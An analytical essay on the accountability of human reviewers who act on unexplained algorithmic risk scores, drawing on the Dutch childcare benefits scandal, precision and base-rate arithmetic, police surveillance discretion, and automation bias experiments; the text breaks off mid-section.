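# Accountability of human reviewers who act on AI scores without stated reasons

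## What does a reviewer have to go on when a score comes without reasons?

Public bodies in many countries use computer systems to sort people and cases by risk. Such a system takes in data about a benefit claim, a visa application or a defendant and produces a number or category for how likely something is, such as an error in the claim or a missed court date. An official then decides what to do, often seeing only the output and not how the system arrived at it. Some people who study this arrangement think it lets officials act without having to justify themselves, while others think it ties officials to a common standard that an auditor can inspect afterwards. One of the best documented cases comes from the Netherlands, where a model for checking childcare benefits ran for more than six years.

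### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high incomes up to 96% for low ones. It pays in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so parents who received too much must repay the difference. The tax service's benefits office, Toeslagen, ran the scheme. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used what it called a risk classification model to select new applications, and changes to existing ones, for staff to examine by hand. A parallel version covered rent benefit.

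State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen explained how the model worked in a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Every month, before the payments went out, Toeslagen ran all its draft awards through the model, which scored each one between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained a mistake. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored under 0.2. Staff had trained the model on thousands of earlier applications that reviewers had found correct or incorrect, and they kept adding the results of new reviews, along with some applications drawn at random.

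*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report completed by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in July 2020, describes the scoring in more technical detail. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each of several dozen indicators, and the score was the sum of those points. The indicators included the distance between home and childcare, the applicant's income, the number of children and whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Not holding it raised the score. Toeslagen removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator judged the indicator's use unlawful and discriminatory.

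Accounts differ on which scores led to manual review. Van Huffelen told parliament that Toeslagen matched the number of reviews to the staff available, so in a month with few staff, they reviewed only the very highest scores. An employee told the regulator that reviewers got the top 100. Toeslagen itself said that reviewers in principle got everything above 0.8, topped up with the next highest scores. Over the whole period, the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications, or more than 300 a month. The practice probably changed over the years. Whatever the rule, the same application could go unreviewed one month and be selected the next.

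Selection put applicants at a disadvantage before anyone had looked at their files. New applicants waited for the first payment, sometimes for several months, and could get into money trouble while they waited. A parent already receiving benefit kept the old amount but did not get the increase she had asked for. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the best known critical account, says that selection meant suspension of benefits. But the passage it cites from the regulator's report describes postponed payment of the new amount, which fits the ministry's version better.

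The reviewer then compared the application with the legal conditions, and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. She had the data in the benefits system, which included nationality because the right to benefit depends partly on lawful residence, and she could telephone or write to the parent. She did not know why the application had come to her. The regulator established that reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score. According to van Huffelen's letter, they did not know the score either, so they received only the file.

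Parents knew even less than the reviewers. Amnesty found that nobody told them a model had selected their application, what the risk factors were or how they had scored. The tax service asked them for more evidence, but often did not answer when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing. The ministry has acknowledged that if documents did not arrive, or if Toeslagen filed them badly, the reviewer could end up cutting a benefit the parent was entitled to. The sums were large because the rules were strict, and a missing signature on a childcare contract could cost a family all the benefit it had received.

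When Amnesty sent the government its findings before publication in August 2021, the government objected that taking citizenship into account did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty answered that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, which is hard to dispute. The objection also fit poorly with the state secretary's endorsement of the regulator's conclusions in July 2020, which she recalled in a letter that December (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). In the formal reply of 26 October, DG Toeslagen's *Reactie op uw rapport* (2021), two members of the cabinet conceded the point. They wrote that the fraud approach had been neither fair nor unprejudiced, and that parents without Dutch nationality had been more likely to be checked for that reason alone. They apologised, noted that the model had been out of use since 2020, and offered to discuss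 where Amnesty's conclusions differed from the regulator's.

The reply did not address the problem that reviewers didn't know why an application had been picked. The letter to parliament a month later addressed it indirectly, by describing a planned successor to the model. Under the new model, an application would qualify for review if it met at least one plain indicator, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. The reviewer would know why the application had been picked and would tell the applicant. Toeslagen tried this on 500 rent benefit applications in the autumn of 2021.

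### Did the reviewers treat selected parents more harshly?

The model does not account for all of the wider scandal that brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021, and Amnesty does not claim that it does. Toeslagen also pursued families through investigations of childcare agencies. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected across both benefits, the compensation office has recognised about 5,500 as victims.

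That figure comes from Toeslagen's own study of the manual reviews, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which is the main evidence on the other side. Staff who had never handled the model's cases went through 600 childcare files that the model had selected and 600 that Toeslagen had picked simply because the benefit was high. Two outside professors checked the design and the results. Reviewers had telephoned the parent or a third party in 96 of the model's files and 77 of the others. When a parent had not fully answered a request for documents, reviewers had sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Both reminder rates are poor, but the model's group was not treated worse. Parents in that group objected or asked for a revision in 67 cases and won 46, while parents in the comparison group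 did so in 81 cases and won 51.

So there is no sign here that reviewers read guilt into the model's selections. Withholding the score could even be defended, because reviewers who don't know it can't rely on it. That gives some protection against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking other evidence. However, the study's staff recorded what reviewers did without judging whether their decisions were right. The study also lacks comparison figures for one of the heaviest consequences, the label "intent or gross negligence", which barred a parent from repaying in instalments. Toeslagen attached that label in 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 childcare cases. Even if the two groups fared equally, both may have fared badly, and nobody now disputes that they did for childcare benefit in those years.

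### Scores, flags, discretion and accountability

A *score* is a number or category that a system assigns to a person or case to express risk, likelihood or priority. The *threshold* is the score at which an organisation has decided to act, and a *flag* is a case sent to a human because its score passed the threshold. The *reviewer* is the human who decides what to do about the flag. Some systems also recommend an action, such as detaining a defendant, and an *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from that recommendation. The Dutch model recommended only that a reviewer look at the file.

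A score is *unexplained* when the person who must act on it does not have access to the reasons for it in that particular case. A reviewer may know that a model uses income and distance, for example, but not know which of them counted against a particular applicant.

*Discretion* is room to choose between actions that the governing rules all permit. Dutch reviewers had discretion to mark a parent for "deviating treatment" after finishing a file. The mark sent every later application or change to manual review as well, and the guidelines gave no conclusive instructions about when to use it. Reviewers used it in 233 of the 600 childcare files from the model and in 186 of the comparison files, the largest difference that Toeslagen's study found between the groups. Some of the office's procedures also stopped a benefit on the day the reminder letter went out, although the law required the office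 to wait until the deadline in the letter had passed. This was not discretion, because it broke the rules.

Discussions of *accountability* usually start with the work of Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an ombudsman, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this view, it is not enough to publish information that nobody can question or to hold a hearing that cannot lead to consequences.

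The Dutch reviewer could answer quite well for her handling of the file, because 561 of the 600 sampled childcare files from the model contain a written report of the review, and parents could object and go to court. She could not answer for the choice of this parent over her neighbour, because she did not know why the model had made it. Merel Koning of Amnesty International spoke of a "black hole of accountability" in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*. That phrase fits the selection but describes the review less well.

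Even a body that can demand answers depends on someone who knows the correct ones and gives them. In 2017 the regulator asked whether nationality was a criterion for extra checks on childcare benefit, and the tax service replied that it was not. The director of Toeslagen did not correct the statement until April 2019.

### Three causes of missing reasons

Sometimes the model's owner could explain the score but chooses to keep the model secret. A company may regard the design as a trade secret, or an agency may fear that people will adjust their answers once they know what affects the score.

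Reasons can also be missing because the model is too complex to trace. A model with millions of adjustable values may combine its inputs in ways that leave even its developers unable to give the reasons for a particular result. Letting an outsider inspect the files does not help much, since the outsider sees the same numbers.

The remaining cause, which is perhaps easier to overlook, is that the organisation has the reasons but the reviewer's screen does not show them. Either someone decided what the screen should display, or nobody thought about it.

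The distinction matters because each cause calls for a different remedy: disclosure, a simpler model or an approximate explanation of the complex one, or a change to the software. In the Dutch case, reviewers lacked reasons mainly because of what Toeslagen chose to pass on, though the case is often attributed to the model's complexity. Amnesty calls the model a black box and stresses that it was self-learning, with the danger that eventually no human understands how such a system reaches a result. But the regulator's investigators obtained eight scorecards, covering March 2016 to April 2019, which listed the indicators and their points. A clerk could follow a total made up of listed points, and Toeslagen could in principle have printed the heaviest items at the top of each file. Toeslagen was also secretive towards parents and the public.

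Self-learning itself caused some harm. The weights changed with each round of training, so an explanation applied only to the version that had produced the score. Toeslagen now says it cannot reconstruct the old selections. If nobody records the reasons for a score at the time, they may be unavailable when a court asks for them.

### The system's reasons and the reviewer's reasons

"The reason" for a decision like this can mean either the grounds for the score or the reviewer's reasons for acting, and neither implies the other. The grounds are the inputs that raised the score. The reviewer's reasons are the considerations she would offer if someone asked her to justify what she did. In a Dutch file, the score might have been high because the childcare centre was far away and the parent's own contribution was small, while the reviewer might have stopped the benefit because the parent never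 sent the contract.

A reviewer can therefore have good reasons for a decision even when the score is unexplained. If she finds that the application lists more hours than the invoice, that is sufficient reason to correct the amount, regardless of why the file was sent to her. This is the best argument for the Dutch design, and it applies to any system that only sorts the queue.

An explanation of the score may still give the reviewer no reason to act. If the screen had shown her that an applicant scored high partly because he was not Dutch, she would have learned something about the model but not whether his claim was correct. An explanation is useful to her if it identifies something that she can check and that the law treats as relevant.

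The reviewer has no reason of her own for some steps, such as the hold on payment. The hold took effect as soon as a case was selected, before any official had formed a view, and rested on the score alone. A careful review afterwards can supply less of the missing justification when an organisation attaches more consequences to the flag itself.

### What a flag tells the reviewer: 575 cases

A reviewer who can see a score still has to interpret it. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, lists several things a forecast of a 20% chance of rain could mean: rain for a fifth of the day, rain on 20 out of 100 days with the same weather, or certain rain over a fifth of the city. The paper adds that many systems' outputs are called probabilities merely because they lie between 0 and 1. A Dutch reviewer who saw a 0.8 would have needed to know whether 80 in 100 such applications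 contained an error, or whether the score only ranked this application above those with a 0.7.

Suppose the system is good and its error rates are known. It scores 10,000 cases, and the suspicion is correct in 100 of them. It flags 80% of those 100 cases and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion correct | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Suspicion wrong | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
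| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The *precision* is the share of flags in which the suspicion is correct, here 80 / 575, or about 14%. Roughly six out of seven flagged people have done nothing wrong. The precision is low because the system also flags 5% of the much larger group of innocent people, which adds 495 false flags to the 80 correct ones. Many readers expect a precision near 80% because the system catches 80 of the 100 true cases, but that figure is a share of the true cases, not of everyone flagged.

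Precision also depends on how common true cases are, which the flag does not show. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were true and the system's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 800 true cases and 450 false ones, and precision would be 64%.

The flag raises the chance that the suspicion is correct from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7. An office that can review only 575 files does much better with the flagged ones than with 575 drawn at random, which would contain about six true cases. But the flag can't separate the 80 true cases from the 495 false ones, because all 575 files carry the same mark. If the reviewer acts on every flag, she wrongs 495 people. If she acts on half of them, picked blindly, she can expect to catch 40 true cases and wrong about 248 people, and the precision is still 14%. Picking the people who already looked doubtful to her improves matters only if her prior beliefs are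 any good. This is called selective adherence, which means following a system's advice when it matches what one already believes.

A displayed score helps a little. Suppose 50 of the flagged cases score above 0.95 and 20 of those are true. The reviewer now knows that this group, with a precision of 40%, deserves attention first, but the score doesn't help her distinguish the 20 true cases from the other 30.

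To get further, the reviewer needs information about the case that the score does not contain, and reasons can direct her to it. If 200 of the 495 wrong flags arose because the childcare centre was far from home, and a phone call in each case shows that the parent works next door to the centre, she can clear those 200. Of the 375 flags that remain, 80 are correct, or about 21%. Cen and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a doctor who knows the grounds for a score can take a new research finding into account at once, while the system would need time to adjust.

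She could also check every file in full without being given reasons, as Toeslagen expected its staff to do. With enough time and complete papers, she would find the 80 this way too. It takes longer, and much of the work falls on the other 495, who have to send in evidence without knowing which entry is in doubt.

Of the selected Dutch applications, 60 to 70% ended in a lower benefit or none, but this should not be read as a precision far above 14% without more evidence. The figure counts parents who had claimed too much, but also parents whose papers went missing and parents who broke a rule that the government now considers too strict. These outcomes then became examples for training the model further. If a reviewer had wrongly marked an application as incorrect, the next version of the model would have learned to select similar applications.

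## Does an unexplained score give the reviewer more discretion, or less?

An office that receives 575 flags but has time for only 100 must choose which to review. The flags all look the same, so they give no basis for choosing. One worry about unexplained scores is that this choice gives the reviewer a power nobody can check.

The argument is that an unexplained score gives the reviewer a respectable answer whichever way she decides. The system flags more people than the office can pursue, so she picks among them. If a man she picked asks why, she can truthfully say that the system flagged him, but she can't add much because she doesn't know what raised his score. If her supervisor asks why she left a woman on the same list alone, she can say, just as truthfully, that a score lacks context and that this one did not convince her. Neither answer has to match her actual reasons.

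Neither answer explains why she distinguished between the man and the woman, though, because the system flagged all 575 people and every score lacks context. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires her to justify her conduct, and a statement that fits every file on her desk does not do that.

### Two reviewers with the same list

Suppose two reviewers get the same 575 flags, and each has time for 100 cases. If each picks at random, each can expect to find about 14 people who are rightly suspected. But on average, only about 17 names will be on both lists, and about 165 people will be investigated by one reviewer but not the other.

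Suppose that 200 of the 575 are foreign nationals and that the first reviewer distrusts foreigners. She takes 80 of her 100 cases from that group. The second reviewer takes 35, roughly the group's share of the list. The office keeps files only on the cases it pursued, each with a note that the system had flagged the person. An appeal body that opens any of these files will find a flagged claimant and a reviewer whose job was to act on flags, so it can't fault either reviewer. Even if somebody noticed that 80 of the first reviewer's cases were foreigners, she could reply that the system must have flagged a lot of them. Nobody could prove her wrong, because the office did not keep the other 475 names.

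An office with these habits would therefore have trouble finding out if a reviewer behaved like the first one, though this does not show that reviewers often do. The argument also applies only where the reviewer does the choosing, which is not the case everywhere.

### Choosing whom to watch

Police officers faced a similar choice long before they had computers. In *The New Surveillance Discretion* (2016), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, uses "surveillance discretion" to mean the freedom to decide whom to watch or investigate before any stop, search or arrest. She asks what used to limit that freedom.

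Her answer is mostly that surveillance took staff and money. A department that wanted to follow a man for a week had to take officers off other work, and advanced equipment was too expensive for most local forces. Judges relied on these limits. In 1991 a federal appeals court saw no need for the government to suspect someone before investigating him, reasoning that agencies with limited staff would rarely investigate people on a whim. Street policing was also visible, so people who disliked it could object.

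Automation removes much of the work of surveillance. A licence plate reader can read up to 50 plates a second and check them against a list of wanted cars. Police in Oakland, California, gave journalists who requested their records 4.6 million scans of 1.1 million plates, collected over three years. One car appeared 459 times. Joh argues that tools like these shift police work from active investigation to passive alerts, and that an officer may be alerted to someone he was not looking for.

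But following up an alert still takes an officer's time. If watching people takes less work and following up does not, the list of possible suspects will grow faster than the force's capacity to investigate them. Officers then have more people to choose from, as in the office with 575 flags.

American search law barely regulates an officer's choice of whom to investigate. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts have generally held that watching someone in public is neither. Police may also talk to anyone who is willing and use much of the information that people have given to third parties. An officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts he can state, to detain someone briefly, but not to start investigating them. Some courts have said that nobody has a constitutional right to be free of investigation.

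That was the law in early 2016, but in 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past phone location records. The ruling restricts access to one source of data, but it does not require police to explain why they picked one person rather than another from data they already hold lawfully.

Courts forbid police to discriminate in choosing whom to watch, but such cases are hard to win. Joh compares them with claims of selective prosecution, where a defendant has to show that the authorities generally do not prosecute others in his position and that they singled him out on purpose, for an arbitrary reason. People who object only to being watched may not get a hearing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court turned away civilians who complained of army surveillance, because the mere existence of a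 data-gathering programme had not injured them. Some lawsuits do go forward, such as one over the New York police's surveillance of Muslims in Newark, which an appeals court revived in October 2015.

### Choices made before the flag

Some systems leave officers almost no choice about whom to approach. In 2013 the Chicago police started a pilot programme to identify people at high risk of committing violence or falling victim to it. The computer analysis used each person's own record and the arrests of their acquaintances. About 400 people with the highest scores went on what became known as the heat list, and an officer visited them at home to warn them about the consequences of committing a crime. Some had no serious convictions. The police needed no particular suspicion for these visits, because a conversation at the door is not a search. The visits could still do harm. Joh cites a newspaper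 report about a man who feared that his neighbours would take him for an informant.

The man was chosen by whoever decided which data to use, how to weigh them and where to end the list, not by the officer at his door. Joh calls this hidden discretion, because the output looks like an objective analysis although people made decisions at every stage of producing it. Arrest records partly reflect where officers chose to patrol and which minor offences they chose to pursue, as do the cards on which officers note whom they talked to on the street. If a department feeds such records into a model, an officer's past choices can influence the scores he later acts on.

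Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reviews academic research on systems that assess how likely people are to break a law or rule, and calls for a ban on them in law enforcement, migration and social security. It argues that governments adopt these systems partly because they assume that technology is objective and neutral. In Amnesty's view, this façade of objectivity raises questions of accountability when someone is harmed and makes it harder for that person to get redress. It is harder for a claimant to know whom to accuse of prejudice when an official justifies a decision by citing a score.

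That is plausible, but the Dutch childcare case supports only part of it. Parents there did not know about the model, so its apparent objectivity can't have discouraged them from complaining, and secrecy did more of the harm. The scorecards also let the regulator see the points given for citizenship, whereas no investigator could have seen a reviewer's private prejudice so directly.

### The case that scores restrain discretion

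People who defend scores often begin by noting how little we can learn about an unaided human decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that human decisions are so ambiguous that the legal system often can't tell whether anyone has discriminated. They conclude that judging how algorithms affect discrimination requires asking whether algorithms make it easier or harder to detect.

Joh's description of police stops supports them on this point. An officer has to justify a stop with specific facts, but he knows which facts courts accept and feels pressure to fit his account to them. Even he may not know the full reason for the stop. Joh quotes another law professor, Jane Bambauer, who calls an officer's sense of what is suspicious an "idiosyncratic, unaccountable, unknowable personal algorithm".

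*Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) argues that algorithms by their nature require far more specificity than is usually possible in human decisions. Somebody has to decide what the system will predict and which data it will use, so it can't work from a vague suspicion. An investigator with access to the system can change one entry, such as citizenship, and see whether the score changes. This test works even if the model is too complex for anyone to explain a particular score.

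Kleinberg and colleagues point out that specificity also makes trade-offs explicit. In the example, a lower threshold would catch some of the true cases that the system misses, but it would also put more innocent people under suspicion. A reviewer who works by instinct makes a similar trade-off without having to put a figure on it, whereas an office that sets a threshold has to choose a figure that others can dispute.

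The four authors' argument about the algorithm also applies to the reviewer. The score exists before she decides and stays the same whatever she does, so anyone who has kept it can measure how far she departed from it. If the office had kept the whole list of 575, an auditor would know that a blind pick of 100 cases would usually include between 26 and 43 foreigners, and that bad luck could not account for the 80 among the reviewer's 100. A claimant who alleged discrimination would also have a list of people in the same position whom the office had left alone, which such claimants usually lack.

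The reviewer might still have a defence if the foreigners on the list had higher scores than the rest. The auditor should then compare people whose risk was about the same. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure of "unjustified" disparities in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*. In hiring, for example, they would count it as discrimination if an employer favoured members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of the employer's intent or whether group membership was an explicit factor. The approach covers human decisions as well as automated ones, so an auditor can use it even if the reviewer never saw a score. The auditor does need good data on everyone the reviewer could have chosen.

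The defenders can also point out that before the system arrived, the reviewer could pick her 100 cases from all 10,000, and that choice would have been hard to assess too. A random pick would have found one true case instead of 14. If the rules now confine her to the 575 flagged cases, she has less room to act on a prejudice than before, even if she still picks freely among them.

### What the benchmark can't show

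When an office uses scores as a benchmark for its reviewers, it measures how often they depart from the system, not how often they make mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly gives foreigners extra risk points, as the Dutch one did, and a fair-minded reviewer decides not to pursue some of those cases. Her record will make her seem to favour foreigners, while a colleague who follows every score will look impartial. To find out who was right, someone would have to investigate the cases she dropped, and offices seldom have time for that.

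It also matters whether anyone with the power to object can see the benchmark. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms, as applied today, can increase the risk of discrimination, and the benefits they describe depend on the right safeguards. The Dutch regulator reported on the citizenship indicator almost two years after Toeslagen had stopped using it.

Joh likewise grants that automated policing produces data that outsiders could audit, which ordinary surveillance rarely does, but she describes how the data stay out of reach. Vigilant, a large supplier of plate readers, had terms that barred police customers from volunteering information about its products to the media without its written consent. In some American cases, prosecutors withdrew evidence rather than discuss a device that tracks mobile phones. Detailed records therefore do little to restrain police who can withhold them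 from people who might object.

### Blame without control

Besides having a real choice or none, a reviewer can have a choice on paper that she is in no position to use. If something goes wrong, she may become what Madeleine Clare Elish, then a researcher at the institute Data & Society, calls a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation at that person's expense.

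One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they believed there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission criticised the way the plant was run and asked for better control rooms, but it also wrote that the incident would have been minor without the human failures.

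Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the blame stopped with them. The designers built a control room that hid the state of the reactor, and the managers kept the plant running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged that morning. The automated system had the correct information about the water but did not relay it to the operators. A reviewer is in a similar position if the software contains the grounds for a score but her screen doesn't show them.

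She is even worse off if she has too little time. If a proper check takes four hours, she can check 100 cases in her 400 hours. If her manager tells her to close all 575 files in that period, she has about 42 minutes for each. The rules may give her full authority to reject any flag, but she often won't be able to find grounds for doing so. She signs the decisions anyway, and when one turns out to be wrong, the file has her name in it but probably doesn't mention the manager's instruction.

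How often this happens in public offices is unclear. Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, and an operator in an emergency has far less time than most caseworkers. In the Dutch scandal, much of the blame fell on senior politicians, as the cabinet resigned and ministers apologised. Still, her argument is a useful challenge to the idea that a human who can say no must be in charge. It also complicates the complaint about unaccountable power, because a reviewer may be free to choose between two flagged people but have no way to question either flag.

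### Capacity, thresholds and records

Whether an unexplained score gives the reviewer more discretion or less depends a good deal on how many flags she gets. If the office can pursue all of them, she doesn't have to choose among them. Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office, came close to this because it matched the number of reviews to its staff and used the ranking to choose which files they got. The Dutch case is therefore a poor example of reviewers choosing their own targets. Fewer flags also leave more time for each case, so the reviewer is less likely to be blamed for errors she had no chance to catch.

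The reviewer's discretion also depends on whether the threshold binds her. If she may open only flagged cases, the system narrows her choice. If she may open any case she likes, a flag gives her one more excuse to act, and the score adds to her discretion. A rule that she must take the 100 highest scores leaves her almost no choice of whom to review. The office could soften that rule by letting her depart from the ranking if she writes down why. If she did so 30 times, an auditor could compare the 30 people she skipped with the 30 she took instead. An auditor could not make that comparison with an unranked list of 575 flags. Strict rules have a drawback, however, because the reviewer may have information that the system lacks. Joh notes that officers who know a neighbourhood can sometimes tell that a suspicious scene is harmless.

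Capacity and thresholds determine how much the reviewer gets to choose, but records matter most, because without them nobody can examine those choices. The office has to keep every flag, including those nobody pursued, along with the scores as they stood at the time. If it keeps only the files on people it investigated, the critics are right about it, however good the model is. If it keeps everything and lets an independent body examine the records, the defenders have the better case, at least when the alternative is an office that relies on hunches. Recording how many cases the reviewer had to close, and who set that number, would help protect her from blame that belongs to someone else.

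Even a complete record is more useful to an auditor than to the man who asks why the office chose him. The record may show that the reviewer treats foreigners and citizens alike across hundreds of cases, but the man will still have heard only that the system flagged him. To give him a better answer, the reviewer would need to have a reason for taking his case and write it down at the time.

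## Why do reviewers defer to a score?

A reviewer with full authority to reject a flag may still accept almost every one. Psychologists began studying this habit in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying an aircraft. They use the term *automation bias* to cover two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem that the automated system did not report. A *commission error* is following an automated recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

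In the example of 10,000 cases, the reviewer makes a commission error if she pursues an innocent person among the 575 flagged when the file would have cleared him. The 20 true cases that the system failed to flag are possible omission errors. But if the office lets her open only flagged files, she can't find those 20, however careful she is. In the psychologists' sense, she defers to the system only when she has other evidence available and doesn't use it.

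### A flight simulator in 1999

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best known experiment on the two errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same study. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

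Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers had set it to not announce six events and to recommend the wrong response to six others. They told the students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who checked them could catch every mistake. The other half of the students faced the same 100 events without the aid.

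| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong recommendation | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

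Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups should raise concern about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them with the 88 ordinary events. Relying on it improved their results on average but hurt them badly on the events where it failed. If their performance on each type of event had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped improving their overall results once it failed on about one event in five, instead of 12 in 100. A flag that is wrong six times out of seven is far less reliable than that, at least for a reviewer who treats it as a recommendation to act and not just to open the file.

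The students had seconds to respond and little to lose, so their error rates cannot be used to estimate precisely how often caseworkers err. The comparison between the groups is more useful. Students without the aid caught nearly all of the six events that students with the aid often missed, so the events were not simply hard to see.

Skitka's group then tested remedies on 144 other students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation, and some were told beforehand that they must verify each one. None of these measures made a reliable difference. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them did help, cutting the average number of wrong recommendations followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce omission errors. An office that adds a second signature or an on-screen warning should therefore not assume that it has dealt with the problem.

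### Attention and time

One explanation is that people have limited attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate problems, but the review's model links them through attention. It reports that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with monitoring the system. The students with the joystick were in that position, as is a caseworker who has to answer the telephone and request documents while a queue of recommendations waits.

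People can also make a commission error by looking at the contrary evidence and giving it too little weight, and Skitka's group designed further studies to distinguish this from not looking at all. Putting the evidence on the same screen as the score helps a reviewer who wouldn't otherwise look, but may do nothing for one who looks and discounts it. Alberdi et al. make a related complaint that the word "over-reliance" lumps together several mechanisms. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all of them.

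The evidence that time pressure makes deference worse is less clear than one would expect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in the computer analysis of tissue samples, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. A caseworker with 42 minutes for a four-hour check can't complete it, regardless of any tendency to defer. It is still uncertain whether people who have enough time defer more when they feel hurried.

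### Belief in the system

People also defer because they think the system is better than they are. In the simulator, students who believed that following the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it often gave wrong recommendations followed fewer of them. These are correlations, and the researchers asked about these beliefs afterwards, so some students may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done.

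General distrust of the aid did little to protect the students from its errors, since people can know that a system makes mistakes without suspecting one in the case at hand. On average, the students thought the aid's recommendations were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed almost two thirds of the wrong ones.

More recent work also finds that attitudes to AI matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowd workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports and mark each one correct or incorrect. The workers were told that the figures came from an AI, although the researchers had prepared them by hand. Among workers who had filled in a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, those with a more favourable view missed more of the wrong figures. The sceptics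 rejected more of the correct figures but were more accurate overall. Workers whose first three figures were all wrong did not do noticeably better on the rest than workers whose first three were all right.

An accurate system can make reviewers defer more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The paper calls this paradoxical. But if only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, a reviewer who checks them all will spend most of her time confirming correct ones, and she'll probably stop checking.

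Kahn and colleagues ran their own experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Including the human analyst helps to separate deference to machines from deference to advice in general, which the experiment with crowd workers could not do. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test earlier. The researchers think military training and exposure to AI may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Still, the result is at odds with the idea that automation bias is a fixed human weakness.

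A reviewer in a public office may also trust a system too much because she confuses the share of true cases it catches with its precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. In the example of 575 flags, the system catches 80% of true cases, but its precision is 14%. Telling her the precision would correct that mistake.

### Fear of blame

Officials often know that they will be blamed more for some mistakes than for others. Suppose a system recommends detaining a man, and the reviewer releases him and he commits a crime. The file will contain the warning and the name of the reviewer who ignored it. If she detains a man who would not have committed a crime, nobody may ever find out. Following the recommendation is then safer for her, even if she doubts it.

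Fear of blame is a persuasive explanation for deference, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. A reviewer deciding whether to stop a benefit has to act in order to follow the flag, so fear of blame could make her hesitate to follow it. A reviewer deciding whether a migrant keeps wearing an electronic tag has to act only if she rejects a recommendation to continue, so the same fear could lead her to accept it. The effect depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing, and on which mistakes come to light.

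There is little direct evidence on blame. The closest finding in the simulator study is that students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong recommendations. The correlation was strong (0.66), but students might also say this to excuse poor performance. In a separate experiment, the same psychologists found that expecting to answer for one's accuracy can instead make people check more.

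### Unequal effort

A reviewer may also accept a recommendation because accepting takes less work. The experiment with crowd workers tested this. Half of the workers who marked a figure as incorrect also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in, while the others only had to mark it.

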